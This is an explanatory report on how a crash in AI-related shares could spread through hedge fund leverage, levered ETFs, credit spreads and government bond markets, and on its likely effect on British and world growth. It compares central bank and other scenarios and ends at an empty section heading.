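Hedge funds make up only about 5% of the non-bank investment sector, according to 刘 (2026), in *IMF：对冲基金快速扩张或放大市场风险*. In *Crowded hedge fund trades can deepen market falls, IMF research finds*, Nordqvist (2026) notes that in ordinary trading they often buy what others want to sell, which can steady prices. But they may stop buying, or start selling, when buyers are most needed.

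### What the prime brokers could lose

In the example, the brokers have lent $60 billion against $100 billion of shares. Even in the worse case they get all their money back, because a fall of 22.8% is well within the 40% cushion and the funds repay part of their debt along the way. A broker loses money only if the shares become worth less than its loan before it can sell them.

That is unlikely for a diversified portfolio, because the Bank's modelled fall of 45% in American shares takes place over six quarters, which would give brokers plenty of time to make margin calls. It is more plausible for a portfolio concentrated in a few fast-moving shares. Sandisk lost almost half its value in July alone, and a broker trying to sell a very large holding can push down the price it receives.

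Brokers may also not know how much a fund has borrowed elsewhere. Several banks had financed Archegos's bets on the same shares, and they all tried to sell when it failed. Credit Suisse alone lost more than $5 billion.

According to *Bank of England’s Breeden Warned Hedge Funds’ Growing Bond-Market Role Raises Spillover* (2026), the IMF warned that leverage, crowded trades and investor withdrawals can force funds to sell at the same time, and that the stress can spill over to prime brokers. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that even banks with no material exposure to a fall in AI assets could suffer through their links with non-banks.

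### Levered ETFs

A levered ETF is designed to deliver a multiple of the daily return on an index or a share. If the index rises by 1%, a 2x fund should rise by 2%. To maintain that multiple every day, the fund has to buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

Suppose investors put £100 into a fund that aims to hold twice their money in shares. It borrows another £100, or uses derivatives that have the same effect, and holds £200 of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, they are worth £180 and the investors have £80 left. The fund now holds 2.25 times its investors' money, so it has to sell £20 of shares to get back to twice £80, or £160.

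The same steps give a general formula. Call the investors' money A, the multiple m and the day's return r. The fund starts the day with shares worth m × A. By the close they are worth m × A × (1 + r), while the investors' money has become A × (1 + m × r). For the next day the fund needs shares worth m × A × (1 + m × r). Subtracting what it has from what it needs gives:

end-of-day trade = A × m × (m − 1) × r

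The Bank of England put American leveraged equity ETFs at around $200 billion. If they all had a multiple of two and the shares they track fell by 10% in a day, the trade would be $200 billion × 2 × 1 × −10%, or $40 billion of sales.

This is a rough figure. With a multiple of three, the same assets would produce sales of $120 billion. If the $200 billion measures the shares the funds hold rather than their investors' money, a multiple of two would produce only $20 billion. A 10% fall in a day is also extreme for the whole market. The S&P 500 has fallen that much in a day only twice since its launch in 1957, in October 1987 and March 2020. Such a fall is less extreme for chip shares, which fell by about 9% on the day of the DeepSeek scare.

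Smaller moves still force funds with higher multiples to trade a lot. A threefold chip fund with $10 billion of assets has to sell $2.4 billion of shares after a 4% fall. The chip index moved by at least 4%, up or down, in nearly half of July's sessions, and each time a threefold fund tracking it had to trade at least about a quarter of its assets.

Inverse ETFs, which rise when shares fall, don't offset this, because they also have to sell after a fall. Their profits mean they need a larger bet against the market. A fund that promises the exact opposite of the market's return has a multiple of −1, and −1 × −2 is 2, the same result as for a twofold fund.

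The Bank itself notes that these funds remain small beside ordinary American equity ETFs, which hold around $15 trillion. Sales of $40 billion would be less than 0.3% of that. But ordinary ETFs have to sell only if their investors withdraw money, while leveraged ones must trade on the day prices move, usually near the close. Other traders can predict those sales. Some will have cash ready to buy at a lower price, which limits the fall, and others will try to sell first.

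Levered ETFs are therefore unlikely to cause a market-wide crash by themselves. They could make a bad day for chip shares noticeably worse, particularly if hedge funds are meeting margin calls on the same shares that afternoon.

### Concentration and momentum

Index concentration works differently, because an ordinary index fund doesn't have to sell a share that has fallen. If AI companies make up half of an index and lose 20% of their value, their weight in the fund falls automatically along with their weight in the index. The fund sells shares when investors take money out. Someone who withdraws £1,000 from an S&P 500 fund causes it to sell about £500 of AI shares, even if they were worried about something else.

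Concentration also means that one piece of news can lower profit forecasts for many companies at once, because so many depend on the hyperscalers. The Bank judged that this dependence made a large fall in expected earnings across the group more likely. In July, investors mostly moved money between AI companies. If a hyperscaler cut its spending because its customers were not paying enough for AI, investors would have fewer places in the sector to move their money.

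Momentum investors buy shares that have done well and sell those that have done badly. July's fall may not have triggered many of their sales, because the shares had risen so much beforehand, but a second fall of the same size could. Suppose a chip share rose from $100 to $200 over a year and then lost 29%, as the chip index did. It would trade at $142, so an investor who looks at twelve-month returns would still see a gain of 42% and might well keep it. Another 29% fall would take the price to about $101 and wipe out almost the whole gain. The investor would then probably sell, along with everyone else who follows a similar rule.

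### Summer 2024

The Bank wrote in its July report that the growth of levered ETFs echoed conditions before the August 2024 sell-off, in which volatility was "substantially amplified".

The news was fairly modest. The Bank of Japan had raised interest rates slightly, and American jobs figures were weak. But many investors had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy riskier assets, and they rushed to reduce those positions as the yen rose. On 5 August the Nikkei 225, Japan's best-known share index, fell by 12.4%, its worst day since 1987. The S&P 500 lost 3%. The next day the Nikkei rose by about 10%.

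The rebound suggests that forced selling caused much of the fall, since the outlook for Japanese companies can hardly have changed that much in two days. This supports the Bank's view that leverage can turn ordinary bad news into a very sharp drop. The episode is a weaker guide to how long an AI crash would last. In 2024 buyers could return quickly because they had little reason to think profits had been permanently damaged. If investors learned that AI would earn much less than they had hoped, prices might stay low after the forced selling ended.

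### Did July make the market safer?

A fall can reduce the risk of another one by driving out the most indebted investors, and there is some evidence that this happened. Situational Awareness, the hedge fund that met its margin calls by selling AI shares, sold much of its portfolio at a discount to Citadel, a larger fund that was not being forced to sell.

Other funds seem to have cut back too. International Business Times' *Goldman Sachs Says Hedge Funds Had Their Worst Underperformed* (2026) quotes Goldman's description of "one of the sharpest hedge fund de-grossing episodes of the past decade". De-grossing means reducing bets on both rising and falling shares. The article appeared on 21 August, about three weeks after the low in chip shares, so the episode probably includes July. If so, hedge funds entered the autumn with smaller positions than the Bank had described in its July report.

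Small investors, by contrast, put record sums into chip ETFs in the last week of July. Levered funds also grow again without new customers when prices recover, because their investors' stakes gain value and the funds borrow more to keep the same multiple. And much of the American market still depends on one technology.

In the autumn, international bodies still regarded leverage as a problem. The IMF thought that rising leverage and concentrated exposures would worsen a fall in AI assets, and it recommended limits on leverage in AI and in non-bank finance, according to *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026). In November the ECB warned that rising leverage and requests for withdrawals could expose investment funds that were short of cash. These warnings are weaker evidence than they look, because the IMF's figures for hedge fund assets end in the first quarter of 2026, before the July fall,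 and the ECB's warning covered investment funds of many kinds. The Bank of England's November finding that hedge fund leverage "remains elevated" concerned the gilt market.

July's fall probably made hedge funds somewhat less vulnerable, at least for a while, but it is hard to know how much of the borrowing they later took on again.

The best argument against the Committee's concern is that markets handled heavy selling in 2026. Chip shares lost more than a quarter of their value and a prominent fund ran into trouble, but there was no crisis and little of the damage spread to other markets. *Equity markets facing increased volatility but resilience is key* (Randall, 2026) reports that in August the index provider FTSE Russell found global share markets more resilient than the AI turbulence suggested. Christian Lundblad, a finance professor at the University of North Carolina, said there was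 "nothing wrong with losses" and that investors who make excessive bets should sometimes suffer for them. The IMF also thought an AI correction would not necessarily threaten financial stability unless other weaknesses amplified it.

Citadel could help because it had money to spend when one fund needed a buyer. Buyers would be harder to find in a faster or broader fall. If several large funds had to sell on the same day, some of the likely buyers might already own the same shares and be facing margin calls themselves.

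## How would an AI crash reach growth in Britain and the world?

A fall in share prices slows the economy indirectly, through people's reactions to it. Shareholders spend less, lenders charge more interest, and AI companies cancel data centres, so their suppliers lose orders. The Bank of England estimated in July that a severe crash could lower British GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year, by 2.2 percentage points. More expensive borrowing accounted for about half of that loss, and lower share prices for a little over a third.

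### The Bank's scenario

In the July Financial Stability Report, Bank of England staff worked out what might happen if investors decided that AI would be less productive and profitable than they had thought. In their scenario, the crash starts in the United States in the near future but has long-term effects. American shares fall by 45% over six quarters, corporate credit spreads rise by 350 basis points, and the dollar falls and stays lower.

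The Bank gave the contribution of each channel as a percentage of the total effect. The table turns these into percentage points of GDP.

| Channel | Part of the total effect | Effect on UK GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | about 36% | −0.8 points |
| Credit spreads | about 50% | −1.1 points |
| Everything else | about 14% | −0.3 points |
| Total | 100% | −2.2 points |

The Bank did not break down the last 14%, which probably includes the weaker dollar and lost trade.

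British GDP is roughly £3 trillion a year, so a 2.2% loss would be around £65 billion, or nearly £1,000 per person. This is serious but much smaller than the loss in the financial crisis of 2008–09, when GDP fell by about 6%. Such estimates normally compare GDP with what it would have been without the crash. If the economy would otherwise have grown by 1.5% a year, losing 2.2 points over six quarters would wipe out nearly all of that growth, and Britain would stagnate, perhaps with a shallow recession.

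A smaller crash would do less damage. If shares in every AI company in the S&P 500 fell as far as chip shares did in July, the index would drop by about 14.5%. That drop by itself would lower British GDP by about a quarter of a percent, assuming the effect is proportional to the fall in share prices. Most people would hardly notice this unless credit spreads rose as well.

### Households that feel poorer

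People who own shares tend to spend more when share prices rise and less when they fall, which economists call the wealth effect. An American household with $200,000 in shares would lose $90,000 in a 45% crash. If it reduced its annual spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, a fairly typical estimate, it would spend $2,700 less a year. As households spent less, shops, restaurants and builders would lose income, and some would cut jobs.

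The effect is largest in the United States, where households keep much of their savings in shares. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, says AI may be keeping the American economy out of recession both through this effect and through spending on data centres.

How much a crash reduces spending depends on how much shares are worth compared with the economy. Suppose households own shares worth 100% of a year's GDP and cut their spending by 3 cents for every dollar they lose. A 20% fall in share prices then reduces spending by 0.6% of GDP. If their shares are worth 200% of GDP, the same fall reduces spending by 1.2% of GDP. The IMF found that American shares were worth more relative to the economy than in the dot-com bubble, according to Nation Thailand's *IMF keeps Thailand at 1.6% growth; warns on AI stocks bubble*. A crash of the same percentage could therefore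 reduce spending by more than the dot-com crash did, even though the IMF thought shares were probably less overvalued than they were then.

Well-off households own most of the shares, and they can often keep spending by saving less. British households are also less exposed than American ones. Many own American shares only through a pension, and someone 20 years from retirement may not know that their pension has lost value.

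### Companies that pay more to borrow

The credit channel is larger for Britain because it can affect companies that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose a British manufacturer has to refinance a £20 million loan. If its credit spread rises by 350 basis points, its interest rate would go from 6% to 9.5%, and its annual interest from £1.2 million to £1.9 million. The extra £700,000 would pay 20 workers £35,000 each. Borrowing to buy a new machine that returns 8% a year would also no longer be worthwhile.

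These costs build up gradually, because companies with fixed-rate loans pay the higher rate only when they borrow again. Cuts in Bank Rate could offset part of the increase. The Bank of England found in July that the total debt of British households and companies was low by historical standards, which should help them cope. Smaller companies with a lot of debt were more vulnerable, particularly those that depend on private credit.

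The Bank's scenario assumes that a crash in AI shares would frighten lenders, which happened only slightly in 2026. If lenders stayed calm again, the credit channel would drop out and the Bank's estimate would fall from 2.2 points to 1.1.

A much larger crash would probably be different, because AI companies now owe so much. If it began with disappointing AI profits, lenders would doubt whether the weaker borrowers could repay.

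### When AI investment stops

One guide to how much the American economy would lose if companies stopped building data centres is how much the boom has added so far. The Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated this in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, using a Federal Reserve model with 284 equations covering households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets.

Companies were spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment in them, or around 2.5% of American GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. But GDP counts only what a country produces itself, so spending on imported equipment doesn't add to it directly. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, and found that the building boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3% and reduced unemployment by 0.1 percentage points.

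The rise in share prices had added about as much again. Together, the two booms had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by 0.3 points. Furman estimated that if the building boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, American growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. If the first year were 2027, when the IMF expected growth of 2.3%, the economy would still grow by about 1.8%.

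A better-known figure is more alarming. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported Furman's calculation that American GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centres and information technology. That calculation only left out the investment, whereas the 2026 estimate also accounts for imports and the Fed's response. If companies had spent less on AI, imports and interest rates would both have been lower, and cheaper loans would have helped other businesses such as housebuilders. The 2026 estimate is therefore a better guide to how much growth a crash would remove.

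The potential loss grows the longer the boom lasts. If above-trend data-centre spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP, Furman expects it to be adding about 0.45% to GDP by the end of 2028. If it keeps growing by 0.5% of GDP each year, the figure is 0.7%. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects total spending of $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*. That averages almost $1.3 trillion a year, about 50% more than companies were spending in 2026, and would be larger relative to the economy than the railway, motorway or telecoms booms.

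The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* warned that investment could also fall even if AI made the economy more productive. Fiercer competition might lower the profit margins investors expect, which could reduce investment and set off an abrupt market fall. Customers would benefit from cheaper AI, but chipmakers would lose orders.

### Exporters of chips and equipment

If an AI crash cut American orders for imported equipment, the direct loss would fall on the companies and countries that make it, and the drop in imports would limit the damage to American GDP. On Furman's figures, the boom had added imports worth about 1% of American GDP, or a little over $330 billion a year.

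Some countries owe much of their recent growth to AI. In October the IMF raised its growth forecasts for South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand, which supply AI hardware (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). These suppliers depend on very few buyers. The United States and China accounted for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*).

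Exporters could lose on price as well as volume. Suppose a memory maker sells 100 chips at $10 each. If customers then want only 80 and the price drops to $7, its revenue falls by 44%, from $1,000 to $560, even though it sells only 20% fewer chips. Memory prices had risen a great deal during the boom, so they could fall a long way.

Every country's imports are another country's exports, so imports cancel out for the world as a whole. Furman's small estimate for the United States therefore understates the global loss. The extra American spending of 1.3% of GDP equals about 0.35% of world output, before counting AI investment in China or the effects of lower share prices.

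Britain would lose few such orders because it makes little of the hardware. But it has the largest pipeline of planned data centres in Europe, and a crash could lead companies to cancel some of them. A weak dollar would also make British goods more expensive for Americans and reduce the value in pounds of British investors' American assets. If the pound rose from $1.30 to $1.45 while American shares fell by 45%, a British pension fund would lose about 51% on those shares. However, imports priced in dollars would become cheaper, helping to lower British inflation.

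### What the scenario leaves out

Bank staff published a result only for Britain, so their scenario does not show how much world growth would fall. They also did not say how far they assumed central banks would cut interest rates, which could greatly change the result. The chapter containing the scenario leaves AI's effects on jobs to later work.

The most important omission is probably a breakdown in other markets. In the scenario, the markets for British and American government debt continue to work well, and the Bank of England acknowledges that the consequences could have been worse if those markets had come under pressure. The Committee's September warning was about several such weaknesses giving way together. The 2.2-point estimate is therefore a reasonable guide to a severe crash in shares and corporate credit, but too low for the worst case the Committee had in mind.

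The scenario is quite pessimistic in other respects. The Bank did not say how likely a fall as large as 45% was, and said the economic effects were no worse than those in earlier tests that British banks had passed.

### Other estimates

Several other organisations have published estimates, but their numbers are hard to compare because each imagines a different crash.

The IMF's estimate is the mildest. It comes from a scenario published in October 2025, in which AI shares have a "moderate" correction and borrowing becomes harder. The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) says this would reduce global growth by 0.4% relative to its forecast, to 2.9% in 2026. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the damage would spread to technology exporters through trade and to other countries through tighter financial conditions, and quotes the IMF as calling the impact "highly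 uncertain". The IMF also described a worse case, in which AI raises productivity less than expected and shares fall further, so the loss of growth could exceed 0.4%.

In a gloomier scenario published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in December 2026, global growth is 0.7 percentage points lower in 2027 and 0.6 points lower in 2028, according to The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world’s economy* (2026). The scenario also assumes that energy prices stay high, so the headline of Common Dreams' *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’* (2026) attributes these losses too directly to an AI crash. We can't use the OECD's figures to measure the effect of a crash in AI shares alone without knowing how much of the damage comes from energy prices.

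Bloomberg's scenario is the closest to a pure AI crash. According to *全球经济面临哪些AI风险* (冯, 2026), Bloomberg analyst Ana Galvao assumes that American shares fall by 20%, uncertainty jumps, credit spreads widen and companies temporarily stop investing in data centres. In this scenario, world GDP is 1.3% lower in the first year, a loss of about $1.6 trillion, and American growth almost stops. The loss could be larger if banks ran into trouble.

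| Estimate | Fall in shares | Other assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, July 2026 | US market falls 45% over six quarters | Credit spreads rise 350 basis points; dollar weakens | UK GDP 2.2 points lower |
| IMF, October 2025 scenario | "Moderate" fall in AI shares | Tighter financial conditions | World growth 0.4 points lower in 2026 |
| OECD, December 2026, from The News International and 冯 | Further fall in global shares | High energy prices; investors demand more for taking risk | World growth 0.7 points lower in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028 |
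| Bloomberg, December 2026, from 冯 | US market falls 20% | More uncertainty; wider spreads; pause in data-centre investment | World GDP 1.3% lower in first year |
| Furman, November 2026 | Gains in AI shares disappear | Data-centre boom ends | US growth 0.5 points lower, then 0.25 |

The size of the fall in shares explains little of the difference between these results. The crash Bloomberg models is less than half as deep as the Bank's, but still takes more than 1% off world GDP. Furman removes the AI boom from the American economy and finds a much smaller loss than Bloomberg, although both assume that investment falls. Bloomberg also assumes that lenders and businesses take fright, which probably explains much of the gap.

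The IMF's October forecast already assumed that the boom in demand for AI would moderate, Kurtenbach reports. A gentle slowdown in AI investment would therefore be consistent with the forecast world growth of 3.4% in 2027, and only a sharper one would reduce growth below that.

### The dot-com crash

The end of the dot-com boom is the best historical test because share prices fell about as much as in the Bank's scenario. The S&P 500 lost 49% between March 2000 and October 2002, and the Nasdaq Composite, which contained more technology companies, lost 78%. The American recession lasted only eight months, from March to November 2001, and GDP fell by less than 1%.

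The American economy suffered more damage than the shallow recession after the dot-com crash suggests. Growth dropped from about 4% in 2000 to 1% in 2001 and 1.7% in 2002. If the economy would otherwise have grown by 3% a year, GDP was more than 3% below that path by the end of 2002. Business investment fell in both years, and unemployment rose from 4.3% at the start of the recession to 6.3% in mid-2003. The crash did not cause all of this, since the attacks of 11 September 2001 also hurt the economy.

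Britain did much better. The FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, roughly halved between the end of 1999 and early 2003, but GDP kept growing by around 2% a year. Rising house prices and government spending supported demand. This suggests that a crash in American technology shares need not cause a recession in Britain, and that the Bank's estimate of 2.2 points is somewhat high unless credit markets do much worse than they did then.

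Central banks also had plenty of room to cut interest rates. The Fed cut its main rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, and the Bank of England cut Bank Rate from 6% to 4%. In November 2026, before any crash, Bank Rate was 4%, which left more room for cuts than in most years after 2008 but less than at the start of 2001.

Some other differences are encouraging. The largest AI companies earn huge profits from their existing businesses, while many dot-com companies had never made a profit. Shares were also less expensive relative to bonds in 2026 than at the end of 1999.

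But the stock market was larger relative to the economy, and spending on data centres had already overtaken the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Debt is harder to compare. Telecoms companies borrowed heavily too, and WorldCom's failure in 2002 was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. The financial system survived the telecoms defaults without a general crisis. AI borrowing is spread across more kinds of lenders, including private credit funds that hardly existed then, so the losses from a similar wave of defaults would be harder to predict.

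### Would the real economy suffer much?

Furman's simulation is the best evidence for the view that an AI crash would not seriously hurt growth. In it, the boom had added only about 0.6% to American GDP, and losing it would produce "nothing resembling a recession". Investment in other industries might even recover if AI companies stopped competing with them for loans and construction workers. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres had fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and spending on new buildings other than data centres and power plants was down 13% in a year.

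A crash would also leave existing AI tools in place. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Fed economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effects on American productivity and jobs were still small, and that most firms used it little or not at all. The economy therefore did not yet rely on AI for much of its output. Data centres already open would keep running, and cheaper computing power might encourage more businesses to try AI.

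The main weakness of this argument is that it treats a crash as the boom in reverse. In the Fed's model, losing $1 trillion of share wealth has about the same effect as gaining it, in the opposite direction. Real crashes often do more damage than this implies because of debt. A company that has borrowed too much can grow a little more slowly in a boom without much trouble, but in a crash it may go bankrupt and lay off all its staff. Furman calls the model "not the definitive truth" and recommends using several methods. In the Bank's scenario, half of the estimated loss comes from higher credit spreads, which suggests how much debt could add to the damage.

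Some of the economic damage would come later. The OECD warned that weaker share prices and more expensive borrowing could delay or cancel data centres, leaving less computing power for future AI. If AI would have made the economy much more productive, several years of delay could do more damage than the initial fall in spending. But if many of the planned data centres would have stood empty, cancelling them would save money that companies could use better elsewhere.

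Central banks would heavily influence how bad the first two years were. Nation Thailand reports that IMF economists thought central banks should be ready to cut interest rates quickly after an AI crash. Furman's estimate assumes that the Fed responds to weaker demand. Cutting rates was harder in 2026 than in 2001, because the war in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices and the IMF expected global inflation of 4.7%. A crash would reduce inflation by weakening demand, so central banks could probably still cut rates, but perhaps later or by less than they did after the dot-com boom.

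## Would an AI crash push government bond yields up or down?

An AI crash would probably lower government bond yields, mainly because central banks would cut interest rates. But yields could jump for a few days if hedge funds had to sell bonds quickly, and they could stay high in a country whose debts began to look unaffordable. Yields on short-term and long-term bonds could also move in opposite directions.

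### Why yields were high in 2026

Someone with money to lend for ten years can buy a ten-year gilt or repeatedly lend for short periods at close to Bank Rate. The gilt's yield therefore depends mostly on the average Bank Rate that investors expect over the ten years. They usually want a little extra, called the term premium, because inflation or interest rates might turn out higher than they expect. If investors expect Bank Rate to average 4% and want a term premium of 0.8 percentage points, the gilt yields 4.8%.

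By November 2026, government bond yields in several advanced economies were close to their highest in two decades. The Bank of England attributed the rise in British yields mainly to higher expected policy rates rather than higher term premia. Investors had expected cuts in Bank Rate before the war in the Middle East raised energy prices. By June, the median respondent to the Bank's survey of market participants expected no change for a year, and in November the Bank raised the rate.

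Some of the pressure on yields had been building for longer. Governments were selling record amounts of bonds while some of their most reliable buyers bought fewer. British pension schemes that guarantee a fixed pension used to buy long-dated gilts with little regard for price, but many have closed to new members and need fewer gilts. The Bank of England cites an IMF estimate that price-sensitive investors, such as investment funds, households and foreigners, now hold at least half of American, Japanese, euro-area and British government debt. Japan's ten-year yield had risen to levels last seen in 1997, partly because the Bank of Japan was raising interest rates. In France, investors were worried about the budget and politics.

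A crash would reverse only some of these pressures. It would lower expected interest rates and reduce AI companies' demand for loans, which may have been raising yields worldwide. Governments would still have large debts to refinance, and pension schemes would still need fewer gilts.

### Why yields usually fall in a crash

Suppose a crash persuades investors that Bank Rate will be 1.5 percentage points lower for three years and then return to its old path. The two-year gilt yield would fall by 1.5 points. The ten-year yield would fall by only 0.45 points, because the cuts affect three of the ten years. If investors also worried about public debt and wanted an extra 0.6 points to hold ten-year gilts, the ten-year yield would end up 0.15 points higher than before the crash, while the two-year yield would still be much lower.

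Investors who move out of shares also lower yields when they buy government bonds. British and American bonds attract these investors because both governments borrow in currencies that their own central banks issue and are very unlikely to default.

The end of the AI boom would also leave more savings for other borrowers. Halving the AI-related borrowing that the Federal Reserve counted in 2026 would have left investors with about $340 billion more to lend to others. But the American government would absorb roughly the same amount if its budget deficit rose by 1% of GDP, so the extra savings would do little to lower bond yields if the crash badly damaged the public finances.

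Yields have fallen in most of the big share crashes since 2000, as these American figures show.

| Period | Main cause | Fall in the S&P 500 | Ten-year US yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2000 to October 2002 | End of the dot-com boom | 49% | 6.2% to 3.6% |
| October 2007 to March 2009 | Financial crisis | 57% | 4.7% to 2.9% |
| February to March 2020 | Pandemic | 34% | 1.6% to 0.8% |
| January to October 2022 | Inflation and rising interest rates | 25% | 1.6% to 3.9% |

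The dot-com crash is the closest comparison, because it also began with overpriced technology shares. Short-term yields fell even further than the ten-year yield, as one would expect when a central bank cuts rates. The American two-year yield fell from about 6.5% to under 2%. Ten-year gilt yields fell less, from a little over 5% to about 4.5%.

However, the American government had a budget surplus in 2000 and debts of about a third of GDP. In 2026 it had a large deficit and debts of around 100% of GDP. Investors looking for safety in 2000 had much less reason than in 2026 to worry about how many more bonds the government would sell.

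In 2022 inflation led central banks to raise interest rates, which pushed down both share and bond prices. Investors who had expected their bonds to make up for losses on shares lost money on both. An AI crash would be more like 2000 if it began with disappointing profits, and more like 2022 if expensive energy and rising interest rates brought down AI shares.

The fall in chip shares in July 2026 is hard to use as evidence because other news was moving bond yields at the same time. A weak American jobs report early in the month would have lowered yields. Then the ceasefire in the Middle East broke down, and Andrew Bailey told the Treasury Committee on 14 July that energy prices had risen again over the previous week. Higher energy prices tend to raise yields.

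The rises in American and British yields by the autumn don't show which way an AI crash would push yields either, because neither rise was measured over only the five weeks in which chip shares fell. At most, the events of July suggest that a 29% fall in one group of shares is too small to dominate the bond market.

### Could governments still afford their debts?

A government's debt is easier to carry when the economy grows quickly. Economists usually measure debt as a percentage of GDP, and this debt ratio changes each year by roughly:

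change in debt ratio ≈ (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio − primary surplus

The interest rate is the average rate the government pays on its debt. The growth rate is that of nominal GDP, which includes inflation. The primary surplus is government revenue minus spending other than interest payments.

If a country has debt of 100% of GDP, an interest rate of 4.5%, nominal growth of 4.5% and a primary surplus of zero, its debt ratio stays at 100%. The government borrows to pay its interest, so its debt grows by 4.5% a year, but GDP grows just as fast.

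Now suppose investors no longer expect an AI boom and forecast growth of only 3.5%. The formula gives (4.5% − 3.5%) × 100% − 0, so the debt ratio rises by about 1 percentage point a year. To stop it rising, the government would need a primary surplus of about 1% of GDP. In Britain that would mean raising taxes or cutting spending by around £30 billion a year.

Lower tax receipts would make this worse. If taxes bring in 40% of GDP and a crash leaves GDP 2% lower than expected, the government collects about 0.8% of GDP less. If it doesn't cut spending, it runs a primary deficit of 0.8% of GDP, and the debt ratio rises by about 1.8 percentage points a year instead of 1.

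The change in yields makes a large difference, but the effect takes years to appear because governments pay the new rate only on new or refinanced debt. The table assumes that growth drops to 3.5%, the primary surplus stays at zero, and a tenth of the debt moves to the new interest rate each year.

| Yield on new debt after the crash | Debt ratio after one year | Debt ratio after ten years |
|---|---|---|
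| Falls to 3.5% | 100.9% | 104% |
| Stays at 4.5% | 101.0% | 110% |
| Rises to 5.5% | 101.1% | 116% |

If yields fall as much as growth does, the damage to the public finances is small. If investors instead become worried and demand higher yields, the debt becomes harder to sustain, which partly justifies their worry. Two countries with the same debt and the same loss of growth could therefore end up with very different public finances, depending on whether investors trusted their governments at the start.

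Britain has some protection because its debt has one of the longest average maturities in the OECD, so a jump in yields would raise its interest costs slowly. Like other governments, though, it has been selling more short-term bonds. Short-term debt lets a government benefit sooner when interest rates fall, but leaves it with more debt to refinance if a crisis pushes them up.

### Are investors counting on AI growth?

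In July the Bank of England wrote that markets expected faster growth from AI to help keep public debt sustainable. If investors lost that hope, they would expect debt ratios to rise faster and might demand higher yields. The Bank thought this risk was greatest in countries with high and rising debt whose growth prospects increasingly depend on AI.

The United States fits that description. AI investment has supported its growth, and the IMF expects the United States and China to drive most of the increase in the world's public debt. But US government bonds are also the assets investors most often buy when they are frightened, so they could hardly be both the worst hit by an AI crash and the main safe haven at the same time.

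Government bonds aren't guaranteed to be a refuge when shares fall. In April 2025, after President Trump announced large tariffs, American shares, government bonds and the dollar all fell, and the ten-year yield rose by about half a percentage point in a week. The Bank's crash scenario also includes a lasting fall in the dollar, which would be easier to explain if foreign investors were buying fewer American assets, including government bonds.

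Britain has grown by around 1.5% a year for the past 17 years, compared with about 2.5% before that. Bailey told MPs that if growth had stayed at about 2.5%, with the same fiscal policy, public debt would now be about 10 percentage points of GDP lower. The formula gives a reduction of about 14 points if debt averaged 80% of GDP, because an extra point of growth would have lowered the ratio by 0.8 points a year.

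Ten points is useful but fairly modest for 17 years of much faster growth. Bailey said it would not have solved all the problems. A downgrade of AI's prospects would therefore make an affordable debt unaffordable only if it were large and lasting, although investors might react all at once.

Another reason to doubt that losing AI growth would raise yields is that expecting an investment boom tends to raise interest rates. Companies want to borrow more, and households that expect to be richer feel less need to save. Hopes for AI may therefore have been pushing yields up overall, in which case a crash would bring them down. The Bank recognised this opposing effect and wrote that the balance between the two effects matters particularly because governments already owe so much. It did not estimate which was larger.

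In the Bank's crash scenario, debt ratios rise but the British and American government bond markets keep working. The scenario therefore includes gradual damage to the public finances but not a rush to sell bonds, which could have made the consequences worse.

### Why losses on shares could make hedge funds sell bonds

Many hedge funds own both shares and gilts, according to the Bank's transaction and survey data. A loss on the shares can make them sell gilts even if nothing is wrong with the British government's finances.

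For example, a fund might have £1 billion of its own money and hold £2 billion of shares and £10 billion of gilts. That is 12 times its own money, the most its lenders and risk managers allow. If the shares fall by 30%, the fund loses £600 million and has £400 million of its own money left. It can then hold only £4.8 billion of assets, but it still has £11.4 billion. Even if it sells all its remaining shares, it has to sell at least £5.2 billion of gilts, more than half of what it holds.

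This example assumes that the fund keeps strictly to its limit and that gilt prices don't change. If investors were buying gilts for safety, the fund's gilts would gain value and offset part of the loss. Many funds also hold gilts as one half of a paired trade. In the cash-futures basis trade, a fund buys a gilt and sells a futures contract on similar gilts, hoping to profit from a small difference in price. When it closes the trade, it sells the gilt and buys back the contract, so it isn't simply betting against gilts. But someone still has to buy the gilt that day, and yields can jump if too many funds are selling.

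Hedge funds' net borrowing in the gilt repo market reached a record of nearly £100 billion in November 2025. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Sees Rising Financial Risks From AI and Lending* (2025) reports that a small number of mostly US-managed funds dominated this borrowing. The total is only a few per cent of all gilts, but the funds must renew much of it weekly or even daily. Pension-related funds also borrow against gilts, usually for longer periods.

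The Bank of England warned in March 2026 that a sharp fall in shares might also lead banks to lend less to hedge funds and other non-banks. In an earlier exercise, the Bank asked financial firms how they would act in a crisis. Banks said they would shorten their repo loans, ask for more collateral and choose borrowers more carefully. Many hedge funds and pension-related funds said they would have to close positions if they could borrow less.

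### Forced selling in 2020, 2022 and 2026

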